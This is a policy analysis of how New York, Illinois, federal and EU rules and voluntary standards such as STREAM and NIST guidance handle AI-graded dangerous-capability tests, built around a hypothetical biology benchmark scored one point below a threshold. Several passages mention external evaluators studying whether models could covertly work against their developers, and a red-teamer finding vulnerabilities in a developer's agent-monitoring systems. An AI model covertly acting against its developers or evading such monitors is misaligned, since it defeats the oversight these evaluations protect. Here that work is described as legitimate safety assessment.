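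The new text broadens the rule on misleading statements in one way and narrows it in another. A developer that had never checked its grader couldn't have *knowingly* misled anyone about the grader's accuracy, so the 2025 text would probably not have applied. Under the new text, as in California, the state can argue that relying on a one-point margin without a check was unreasonable. But the 2025 text expressly covered omissions, so a developer that knew its grader failed 30% of good answers would have had trouble leaving that out of its test records. Under the new text, the state must show that the omission makes a published statement misleading.

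### The reasons for the change

Hochul's approval memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine quotes, calls the changes "clarifications" and mentions frameworks with "standardized criteria to promote transparency". In her press release, which EIN Presswire copied as *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, she says building on California's law creates a "unified benchmark" among leading technology states. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found no public explanation for the shift and suggests SB 53's approach probably seemed less vulnerable to an industry backlash.

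A common standard is a reasonable aim, since developers sell the same models in New York and California. It may also have offered some protection from federal challenges. On 11 December 2025, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, partly because he objected to 50 conflicting sets of rules. But neither reason required dropping the duty to keep test records, because a developer could publish a California-style framework and still keep a detailed file on each test.

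Industry had complained about the cost. Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025) warned that recording information about tests might push smaller startups and research organisations out of the market. This seems unlikely, because the duty applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing, and universities were exempt for academic research. For a developer with that much to spend, keeping the questions, prompts and marking schemes from tests it has already run is a small expense.

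The AI Alliance, whose members include IBM, Meta and Oracle, had a better objection. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* quotes its letter, which said the protocol would create "layers of busy work" without clear standards for what counts as a satisfactory procedure. A developer could indeed have complied with the recording duty by keeping perfect records of a bad grader. But the amendment sets no standard for testing either, and it drops the duty to keep the records that would have let someone else find the problem.

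The bill's sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, welcomed the agreed version. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) presents it as a victory over millions of dollars of lobbying by technology companies. Bores said in the governor's press release that it moved beyond California's SB 53 in significant ways. His claim is fair on incident reporting, for which New York allows 72 hours and California 15 days. On test methods, New York's version goes further only in its more demanding wording about frameworks and in having a regulator that can write rules.

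### Does "in detail" add anything?

California's SB 53 requires a framework describing how a developer "approaches" ten subjects, while New York's law requires one that "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" an almost identical list. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two laws require identical frameworks.

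That may prove true in practice, because most developers will want to publish one framework for both states. But the wording differs, and the change looks deliberate because New York's drafters kept so much of California's text. A developer can describe its approach by stating its intentions, but to describe in detail how it handles something, it has to explain what it does.

The difference matters most for the second item on the list, which covers how a developer defines and assesses its thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The brief description that would satisfy California doesn't mention a grader. It would be short on detail for New York because it omits how the answers are scored. The developer would probably have to add that an AI model grades the answers using a marking scheme, which is level 3 on the disclosure scale.

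It's harder to argue that New York requires more than that. A framework covers all of a developer's frontier models, and the developer may use different graders for different tests, so the framework could reasonably describe the method without naming the graders. The transparency report for each model need only summarize the assessments and their results, as in California, and the phrase "in detail" doesn't apply to it.

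The Attorney General can seek a fine if a large developer fails to publish "a compliant document", so the state could sue over a framework that was too vague. If that threat made developers write more detailed frameworks, readers in California would benefit too.

### The worked example under both texts

| Text | Document | Who can read it | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Safety and security protocol | The public, with redactions | 3, possibly 4, but without the score |
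| 2025 | Test records | The developer, unless the state obtains them | 4 and part of 6 |
| 2026 | Frontier AI framework | The public, with redactions | 3, in general terms |
| 2026 | Transparency report | The public, with redactions | 2 at most |

From January 2027, the public could learn from the transparency report that the model scored 34, or perhaps only that it scored below the threshold. The framework might also state that the developer uses AI graders. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 text requires the developer to disclose its grader's error rates (level 5). An investigator could have worked them out from the records required by the 2025 text, but not from the documents required by the 2026 text.

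### What the new office could require

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services, will implement the Act. Large frontier developers will pay the office's running costs. A large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, which it must renew at least every two years. The office can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The office can decide what other information the form must contain, though a registration form seems an unlikely place to require details of test methods.

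Section 1429 is a better basis for that because it lets the office adopt rules to implement the Act and "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking authority as broad and says the department may seek a leading role in AI regulation like the one it already has in cybersecurity. No California agency has a comparable power under SB 53.

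The office could probably use this power to require disclosure of evaluation methods, including the grader's name and prompt. The section's list of possible requirements, which includes sending frameworks to the office, is explicitly not exhaustive. The legislature's findings also repeat California's call for standardized disclosures, and a standard description of how developers score their tests would fit that aim.

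A developer challenging such a rule could point out that "consider" is weaker than "adopt". It could also argue that the legislature enacted a duty to keep replicable test records and then repealed it, so the office shouldn't bring it back. This second argument would be a serious objection to a rule that copied the 2025 clause, but it would carry less weight against a rule requiring developers to report a grader's error rates, because neither version of the Act included that requirement.

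The office may also lack the power to require an expert check of a grader's accuracy if the developer has never done one, because the section refers to reporting and publishing information. The office could instead require developers either to report their grader's error rates or to state that they haven't measured them. The hypothetical developer would then have to disclose, next to a score one point below its threshold, that nobody had checked the grader.

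The office has so far dealt with registration and filing deadlines. It opened its registration portal in November 2026, and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide from late November, reports that under the department's guidance, the summaries on internal use are due 30 days after each quarter ends. The guide mentions no proposed rule on how developers test their models or grade the answers.

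The office is also new and small. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that the office's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, was appointed in September, and that Hochul is looking for ways to build on the Act. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, gives the example of a "kill switch" for AI, which has little to do with evaluation methods.

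The state has also launched a research centre at Binghamton University that will test advanced AI systems. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the centre will help the office review developers' safety frameworks. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. Its researchers would have been well placed to use the test records that the 2025 text required. Without those records, they can run their own test on a released model, but if it scores 40 where the developer reported 34, they may be unable to tell whether the difference comes from the questions, the elicitation or the grader.

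## Independent audits and embedded evaluators: who can check a developer's methods

Someone with access to a developer's records could find out how accurate its grader is, even if the developer doesn't disclose this. An auditor who wants to know whether anyone has checked the grader only has to ask for the record of the check. To measure the grader's accuracy, an expert has to re-mark a small number of answers. In the worked example, the grader failed 66 answers, 12 of them wrongly. A biologist who re-marked 15 of those 66, chosen at random, would have a 97% chance of finding at least one of the mistakes. At 15 minutes per answer, this would take less than four hours. When the score is one point below the threshold, a single mistake should be enough to prompt a fuller check.

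### What an Illinois auditor checks

Illinois SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires this. California legislators removed the audits from SB 53 shortly before the final votes, according to Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*.

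The rest of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is similar to California's law. One difference is that the summaries in the transparency report must be machine-readable, which will make scores easier to compare but won't show how the developer graded the answers.

The auditor checks "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which covers frameworks, transparency reports and misleading statements. The law doesn't expressly require the auditor to assess whether the developer's tests are sound. Suppose the hypothetical developer's framework promises a test and a threshold of 35 but doesn't mention grading. The auditor would find that the developer ran the test and that the model scored 34, and could then report full compliance without learning that an AI model graded the test.

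A careful auditor would have grounds to go further. The same section prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with California's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. To report on compliance with that rule, the auditor must consider whether it was reasonable to publish the 34 without a warning, and can hardly judge that without asking how the developer knows the grader is right. Another section, on equivalent federal laws, refers to audits of a developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks", which suggests that legislators expected auditors to examine the assessments themselves.

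The audit report must also include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls. In accounting, these are the procedures a company uses to catch errors in its own figures, and having an expert check a grader serves the same purpose. But the law's only example of a control is giving senior staff responsibility and authority for compliance, so an auditor could probably meet this requirement without looking at any test.

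The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. That would include the grading prompt and the model's answers if the auditor considers it part of its job to check the score's accuracy. If the auditor takes a narrower view, the developer could refuse to provide them. The developer can also require the auditor to read material on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions are sensible for answers about toxins, and a biologist could still re-mark 15 answers under them. However, the auditor must have experience working with specialists in frontier model safety, who may know nothing about biology.

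Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. The report must describe the audit's methodology and the kind of information the auditor reviewed, so readers may be able to tell whether the auditor examined grading. But the developer makes the redactions, under rules like California's, so it could remove a finding about its grader as a trade secret. The law gives the auditor no right to object, and it entitles the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency only to the redacted version.

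OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, which passed the Illinois House 110–0. TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, replied that specialist firms and the large accounting firms could already do the work. Both are partly right about grading. An accounting firm can easily confirm that a promised expert check took place, but two competent auditors could disagree about whether an unchecked grader makes a published score misleading.

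### Two federal proposals

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would require annual audits much like those in Illinois. The largest companies would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill in July 2026, and Congress hasn't passed it.

| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act audit | FRONTIER Act verification |
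|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Annual revenue above $500 million | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development |
| What the reviewer decides | Whether the developer complied with the law's main section | Whether the developer complied with its own framework | Whether the framework, risk monitoring and safeguards are adequate |
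| Access | Materials | Materials, records, staff and systems | Materials, records, staff and systems |
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Licence for the reviewer | No | No | Yes |

The bill's transparency report must cover each assessment of catastrophic risk and its results, but not the test methods. The bill's rule on misleading statements is weaker than California's because it applies only when a developer knowingly gives a false impression in that report. A developer that had never checked its grader would probably not break this rule, as under New York's 2025 text.

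The compliance audit would miss an unchecked automated grader if the developer's framework didn't mention grading. Under the bill, however, the Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment, including for how developers assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. Those requirements could include a duty to have experts check automated graders, and the auditor would then have to look for evidence of the check.

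Even without such a rule, the licensed verifiers would have a better chance of finding a bad grader. They would judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, and a score six points too low would distort that comparison. The bill protects them from almost all lawsuits, but they would still have a reason to question a score, because they could lose their licence if a model they had verified turned out to fall short, unless they had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

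The Under Secretary could order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings, and obtain the unredacted report and supporting materials. If the verifier had asked biologists to regrade the answers, the government could get their verdicts, which comes close to level 6 on the disclosure scale. But the bill doesn't list the accuracy of tests among the things a verifier must assess. The nearest item is "risk-monitoring". Another item, "mitigation of detected risks", wouldn't cover a capability that went undetected because of the grader.

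Section 9 of the bill would also bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers to disclose the results or methodologies of tests for catastrophic risk, or to undergo audits. New York's new office could then no longer require developers to report their graders' error rates. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 as the clause's targets, so the word "new" does not appear to protect laws already in force. States could still enforce general laws, including the Unfair Competition Law that California is using against OpenAI.

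The Under Secretary would largely determine whether this trade improves the checking of graders. Strict framework requirements would achieve more than any of the three state laws does now. If the requirements were vague, the public would lose California's rule on unreasonable statements, and only the largest companies would face a review of whether their safeguards are adequate.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published the draft in October 2026. Under the draft, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

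Under the FRONTIER Act, an organisation applying for an evaluator's licence must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it plans to use, and the Under Secretary must find them adequate. Removing the licence would make it easier to find evaluators, which matters because few organisations have the skills, but a developer could then choose an evaluator that accepts test scores as given. An unlicensed evaluator could still discover the twelve answers wrongly marked as failures, but no official would have checked beforehand that its methods were likely to find them.

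### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

Some developers already let outsiders examine their internal work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared the evaluators to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it free use of their models.

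A separate METR project, which ran from August to October 2026, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and gives an idea of what insiders can find. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from Anthropic's public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once but otherwise kept its earlier pace. METR also had benchmark scores for unreleased models, and with these included, scores had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In a companion review, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

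METR has made similar discoveries about safeguards. According to its list of its work, a staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. The list also includes an October 2025 review of the methodology behind OpenAI's gpt-oss models, so developers sometimes let outsiders examine their methods as well as their models.

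Publishing such findings is harder. For the acceleration project, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and could publish its overall conclusions about risk. METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

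Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the evidence was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. Neither reason applies well to a grader's error rates. A competitor would gain very little from learning that a grader fails 30% of good biology answers, so a narrow right of redaction shouldn't cover such figures.

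METR's staff could therefore discover an unchecked grader at Anthropic if they asked about it. They may not ask, because much of METR's published work concerns sabotage and the monitoring of AI agents, and no rule requires them to examine biology tests.

An unchecked grader for such a test is less likely to be discovered at OpenAI. The company had already invited outside groups to run their own tests, including tests of GPT-5 on laboratory planning and cyberattacks, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four assessors to work on its internal models. It linked these agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had committed to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

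Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms at length:

| Assessor | What it examines | Limits on access or publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
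| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | No publication of results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

None of these agreements covers tests of whether a model can help with a biological weapon. Transluce comes closest to checking graders, because any review of the quality of alignment evaluations should ask how OpenAI scores them. If Transluce found that nobody had checked a grader that OpenAI also used for biology, that would be a warning that the biology scores may be unreliable. Its first assessment lasts only six weeks, but a longer one planned for early 2027 would also cover how test results affect decisions to release models.

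Apollo's terms could make it particularly hard to report that a check was never done. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee mentioned that nobody had compared a grader with human experts, there would be no document to prove it, so Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report that and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions.

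Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that OpenAI has too much control over the process, since in many cases it approves the research teams' members and chooses which staff they can interview. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Zvi agrees that the agreements fall short of this, but considers the assessors credible and their projects worthwhile. He adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which will be an Illinois auditor's main task.

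### Is access enough?

One objection to compliance audits is that the developer writes the promises the auditor checks, and vague promises are easy to keep. A clean report could also mislead readers into thinking the auditor had confirmed the score of 34. Defenders can reply that an outsider with enough access finds things that no rule required the developer to disclose, as METR did at Anthropic. The same could be true of a grader, which a biologist with the right files could check in an afternoon.

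Access seems to matter more than the content of the framework for discovering a bad grader. But it helps only if the evaluator's scope includes grading, and OpenAI's agreements show how easily grading can be left out. Access also doesn't determine what happens after the discovery. If METR's staff found that nobody had checked a grader, they could criticise Anthropic, but they could call it a breach of the company's framework only if the framework had promised a check. An Illinois auditor would have to report such a breach if it was a material deviation, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $3 million. The Illinois audits would therefore be much more useful if developers added a sentence to their frameworks promising an expert check of every automated grader.

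Auditors also have to deal with the volume of material. When two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they had six days on site at OpenAI and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones notes that, according to their report, the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". An auditor with thousands of answers to regrade would be tempted to do the same, and would then need to check the AI's grading. Both the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act require audit reports to describe the auditor's methodology, but neither requires the reports to include error rates for any AI model the auditor uses.

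## Reporting standards that address automated grading, and how they could acquire legal force

Neither the EU Code nor any of the state laws specifies how a developer should describe an automated grader. A voluntary standard called STREAM does, in three of its 28 criteria, and government bodies have published advice on checking graders. Developers can ignore both for now, but such texts could become binding in several ways.

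### How STREAM works

*STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out what a system card or similar report should disclose about benchmark tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. Tegan McCaslin, an independent researcher, wrote it with seven co-authors from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio, the policy institute GovAI and Stanford University. The three lead authors each extended an earlier checklist by co-author Luca Righetti, then merged their drafts. Twenty-three experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies commented. Five people also used a near-final version to score two recent reports, and the team reworded criteria in response. The team published version 1 in August 2025 and plans to revise it as the science develops.

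The criteria fall into six categories: relevance to a threat (3 criteria); test construction, grading and scoring (9); elicitation (3); the model's performance (3); a human or other baseline (5); and interpretation of the results (5). A report earns one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for meeting a stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. The information has to be in the report itself, so a developer that uses a published benchmark can't get credit for its grader's accuracy by citing the benchmark's original paper.

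STREAM has separate grading criteria for people and for AI models:

| | Human graders | Automated grader |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, minimum | Qualifications and any institutional affiliation | The base model |
| Identity, full credit | Also the number of graders and how the developer recruited them | Also whether the developer fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model, and how |
| Process, minimum | The instructions and marking scheme in brief, and whether grading was blind | The instructions and marking scheme in brief, and how the grader judged answers |
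| Process, full credit | Also the number of graders per answer and how they settled disagreements | Also an example prompt, redacted if necessary, whether the grader marked each answer more than once, and how the developer combined the grades |
| Agreement, minimum | Whether the graders largely agreed | Whether the developer compared the grader with experts, with another AI grader or with nothing; if with experts, their number and qualifications |
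| Agreement, full credit | A suitable statistic, or a statement that none is suitable and a description of the disagreements | A suitable statistic, and whether the comparison covered all the answers or only some; or a brief explanation of why there was no comparison |

For both kinds of grading, the report must also describe who wrote the marking scheme and how its quality was checked. A report that met all of these criteria would reach level 4 on the disclosure scale and part of level 5. That is more than the Code or the state laws clearly require.

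### What a full score leaves out

A developer that never checked its grader still gets full credit for the agreement criterion if it briefly explains why it didn't. In the worked example, it could report the score of 34 and say that it had no time for expert marking. The reader would at least learn that nobody had checked the grader, which is useful when the score is one point below the threshold.

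Comparing the grader with another AI grader also earns credit, even though two graders can agree and both be wrong. The statistics STREAM suggests (Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and Spearman's rank correlation) also don't show whether a grader is too harsh or too lenient. In the standard's model answer, three microbiologists mark a random 192 of 1,920 answers, and their grades have a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the grader's. A grader could have that correlation while scoring every answer 20 points too high. The hypothetical developer could get full credit for reporting its kappa of 0.62, but readers couldn't use that figure to correct the 34.

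These gaps are partly deliberate. The standard was designed to add little to the work of running a rigorous test and to cover only the quality of reporting. A report on a badly flawed test can therefore satisfy every criterion, as long as it gives outsiders enough information to find the flaws. However, the criteria may not require enough information for outsiders to find flaws in the grading.

### NIST and the International Network

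The main US government text is AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST published an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The practices are voluntary, and NIST wrote them mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. They cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

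In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science used AI 800-2, then still a draft, as a basis for its own best-practice paper. The paper advises developers to validate AI graders against human judgements, whereas STREAM only requires them to report whether they did so. It also recommends using the same graders and marking schemes for every model in a comparison. Otherwise a new model might appear safer than the last one only because the developer had switched to a harsher grader.

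According to the paper's section on elicitation, evaluators should not adjust prompts using the data from which they report final results. The same applies to grading prompts. If a developer rewrites its grading prompt until the automated grades match the experts' on 200 answers, the agreement on those 200 will overstate how well the grader does on new ones.

The Network also suggests prediction-powered inference, a way of combining many machine grades with a few expert ones. The evaluator takes the grader's average over all the answers, has experts mark a random sample, and adds the average difference between the experts' marks and the grader's on that sample. Suppose experts mark a random 50 of the 100 answers in the worked example. They would typically find six good answers that the grader had failed and three bad ones that it had passed, so the grader's score is too low by three in 50,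 or six percentage points. Adding this to the grader's 34% gives 40%. A developer that uses expert marks only to justify its choice of grader does not make this correction.

NIST has since turned to tests of uplift, meaning how much a model helps people carry out a task. Its draft on these tests, SP 2400-801, came out on 24 November 2026 and is open for comment until 22 February, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term federal agencies must now use instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.) Uplift studies often produce written plans that need grading, so they can have the same problem with graders.

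### A model disclosure for the worked example

The table below shows what the developer could publish if it met STREAM's criteria for full credit, followed the Network's advice and added the grader's error rates. The details are hypothetical.

| Item | Disclosure | Does STREAM require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 100 questions about a hazardous laboratory technique, one answer to each, with a redacted example | Yes |
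| Threshold | 35, set before the test | Yes |
| Grader | Model G, version 2.1, not fine-tuned | Yes |
| Instructions | The grading prompt, with hazardous passages removed; one grade per answer | Yes |
| Marking scheme | Two biologists with doctorates wrote it, and two others reviewed it | Yes |
| Expert check | Three biologists with doctorates marked 200 answers from recent versions of the model, without seeing the grader's verdicts. They judged 100 good and 100 bad. The developer hadn't used these answers to write the grading prompt | In part |
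| Sensitivity | 70% (70 of 100; 95% interval 60% to 78%) | No |
| Specificity | 90% (90 of 100; 95% interval 83% to 94%) | No |
| Score before correction | 34 (95% interval 25 to 44) | Yes |
| Corrected score | 40 (95% interval 22 to 58) | No |
| Conclusion | The test doesn't rule out the capability, so stronger safeguards will apply | Yes |
| Withheld material | A government institute has seen the questions and the full prompt, and confirms this description | Yes, to get credit for details withheld as hazardous |

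The interval for the corrected score allows for the small size of both the test and the expert check, but the test's size adds more uncertainty. Even if the developer knew the grader's error rates exactly, the interval would run from about 25 to 55. With 1,000 test answers and the same expert check, it would run from about 30 to 50. All of these intervals include 35, so the developer can't honestly claim that the model is below the threshold.

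Experts would still need to mark some of the new model's answers, in case the grader's error rates have changed. For a test this small, they could mark all 100 answers in about 25 hours, and the developer wouldn't need the correction. The form is more useful for a test with thousands of answers, or one that the developer repeats on every new model.

Another NIST publication, AI 800-3, describes a method that often gives more precise intervals than these, and illustrates it with 22 models on three benchmarks. Those benchmarks have fixed answers, so the illustration doesn't cover an AI grader's mistakes.

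### Frameworks in California and New York

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it approaches incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If the final version of NIST's AI 800-2 recommended an expert check of every AI grader, a developer could write in its framework that it follows AI 800-2, and that promise would bind it like any other in the framework.

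This route is weak until a developer makes that promise. The developer can instead write that it "considers relevant standards where appropriate", which describes an approach but commits it to almost nothing. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle standards, which makes such vagueness harder to defend, but a developer could still explain in detail why it doesn't follow a particular standard.

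It is also debatable whether voluntary NIST guidance counts as a national standard. STREAM has a weaker claim to be an industry consensus, since comments from a few company reviewers don't commit their employers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes several of the largest developers, would be better placed to establish one. It already publishes technical reports on implementing frameworks, and its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) is the first in the series to deal with a specific type of risk. If the Forum's members agreed to publish their graders' error rates, a developer that didn't would have to explain how it approaches an obvious industry consensus.

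### The EU Code's moving standard

The EU route depends less on developers' consent, because the Code's "state of the art" goes beyond what providers already accept as best practice. A method can therefore become part of the standard before most developers have adopted it.

For this to happen, the AI Office would have to treat expert checks of graders as state of the art when it questions a signatory. The signatory would then have to adopt the practice or show that its own method was at least as good. The Network's advice is more useful here than STREAM, because the duty concerns how developers run evaluations, while STREAM concerns how they describe them. The EU belongs to the Network, and the AI Office's safety unit contributed to a series of best-practice posts by Network members, according to ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's post in that series. It would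 therefore be awkward for the office to dismiss the Network's advice.

The AI Office could still use STREAM when questioning signatories. They have to describe how they scored their evaluations, and the office could ask them for the information covered by STREAM's three criteria on automated graders. This is the most promising route to a duty to check graders, and it requires no new law. But the AI Office would have to take an interest in grading, and the public might never see the answers.

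### Harmonised standards

A harmonised standard would have a clearer legal effect. The Commission would first ask the European standards bodies, usually CEN and CENELEC, to write one for general-purpose models. Experts would draft it, national standards organisations would vote on it, and the Commission would publish a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a provider that followed the standard would be presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. A provider could use another method but would have to show that it was adequate.

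If the standard set a minimum sample size for checking graders, most providers would probably comply to get the presumption of conformity. But a standard for testing frontier models could take so long to write that it would be out of date before it was finished. The standards for high-risk AI systems, which the Commission requested from CEN and CENELEC in 2023, were delayed, and this was one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules. If the standards bodies refuse a request or miss its deadline, the Commission can adopt common specifications itself, which have a similar legal effect.

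### A New York rule or a federal contract

New York's new AI office could make disclosure compulsory sooner. It would publish a proposed rule, take comments for at least 60 days and adopt a final version. The office could copy STREAM's criteria on automated graders into the rule, remove the credit for explaining why there was no check, and require sensitivity and specificity in place of any agreement statistic. Writing these requirements into the rule would be safer than referring to STREAM as a whole, because a reference would normally cover only one edition, and later improvements wouldn't bind anyone until the office amended the rule.

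This is the strongest route to public disclosure of error rates in the United States, although a developer could challenge the office's authority and the FRONTIER Act would block such a rule. The bill would also open another route, because the official who set minimum requirements for frameworks would work in the Commerce Department, which also contains NIST, and could adopt NIST's practices. California would need a new statute.

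Government contracts could also make the guidance binding. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* cites the example of NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls that federal contractors must now implement under procurement rules. An agency buying access to a frontier model could likewise require the seller to follow AI 800-2. Most leading developers want federal customers, so they would have a strong reason to comply. However, the test results might go only to the agency.

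### Objections to making the standards binding

NIST says that consistent practices for evaluating AI "are only beginning to emerge". The Network's first statement on automated tests, in February 2026, was a list of key practices and open questions, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). A law that fixed a method now could force developers to keep using it after researchers had found a better one. This is a good argument against requiring, say, 90% sensitivity, especially when experts disagree about the right marks, but a poor one against disclosure. A developer can report how often its grader agreed with three biologists before anyone has settled what the best grader is, and researchers need such figures to improve the science.

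Publishing questions and answers is more likely to reveal hazardous information than publishing error rates. STREAM lets a developer withhold sensitive details without losing credit if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body provides a statement about them for the report. This works only if such a body has the time and expertise. Readers would also need to know whether the body had regraded any answers or only received the files.

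Reporting takes little work. STREAM comes with a three-page template and reports that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. The expert check is the expensive part, and it often falls in the last weeks before a release, when safety teams are busiest. A developer could reduce the pressure by checking its grader on an earlier version of the model and having experts mark a smaller sample from the final one. The Network leaves open which practices evaluators with few resources should prioritize, but companies with revenue above $500 million can afford both the reporting and the expert check.

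Gaming is the objection I would take most seriously.

Developers would choose which answers the experts marked and which statistic to publish. The hypothetical developer could truthfully report 82% agreement, or check the grader only on easy questions. STREAM uses concrete questions, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, to discourage superficial compliance, but applying its criteria still takes judgement. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) usually had two analysts score each test separately, settled disagreements as a group and invited the companies to respond. A regulator would need a similar procedure, or narrower requirements that leave less to interpret. A rule could require developers to report the grader's sensitivity and specificity, with the number of answers behind each, from a random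 sample of the tested model's own answers. A developer could still pick lenient experts, but it would have to state their qualifications, and an auditor could have other experts mark the same sample.

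## What developers' 2026 reports say about their graders

Developers published details of their dangerous-capability tests before any law required it. In October 2025, Reed and colleagues used STREAM, the voluntary reporting standard, to assess that spring's reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports were unusually detailed for their time, so the comparison describes the industry's better reporting shortly before the EU Code's duties and the state laws took effect.

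### The 2025 baseline

Reed and colleagues scored each chemical or biological benchmark separately. At most 23 of STREAM's 28 criteria can apply to one benchmark, because some are alternatives (a test has either human or automated graders, for example). At least one report met 16 of the 23 at least partly, but no single test came close. OpenAI's best-reported test was ProtocolQA, its short-answer questions about faulty laboratory protocols, which at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria. Anthropic's best-reported test met 11 of 23, and Google's met 5 of 19.

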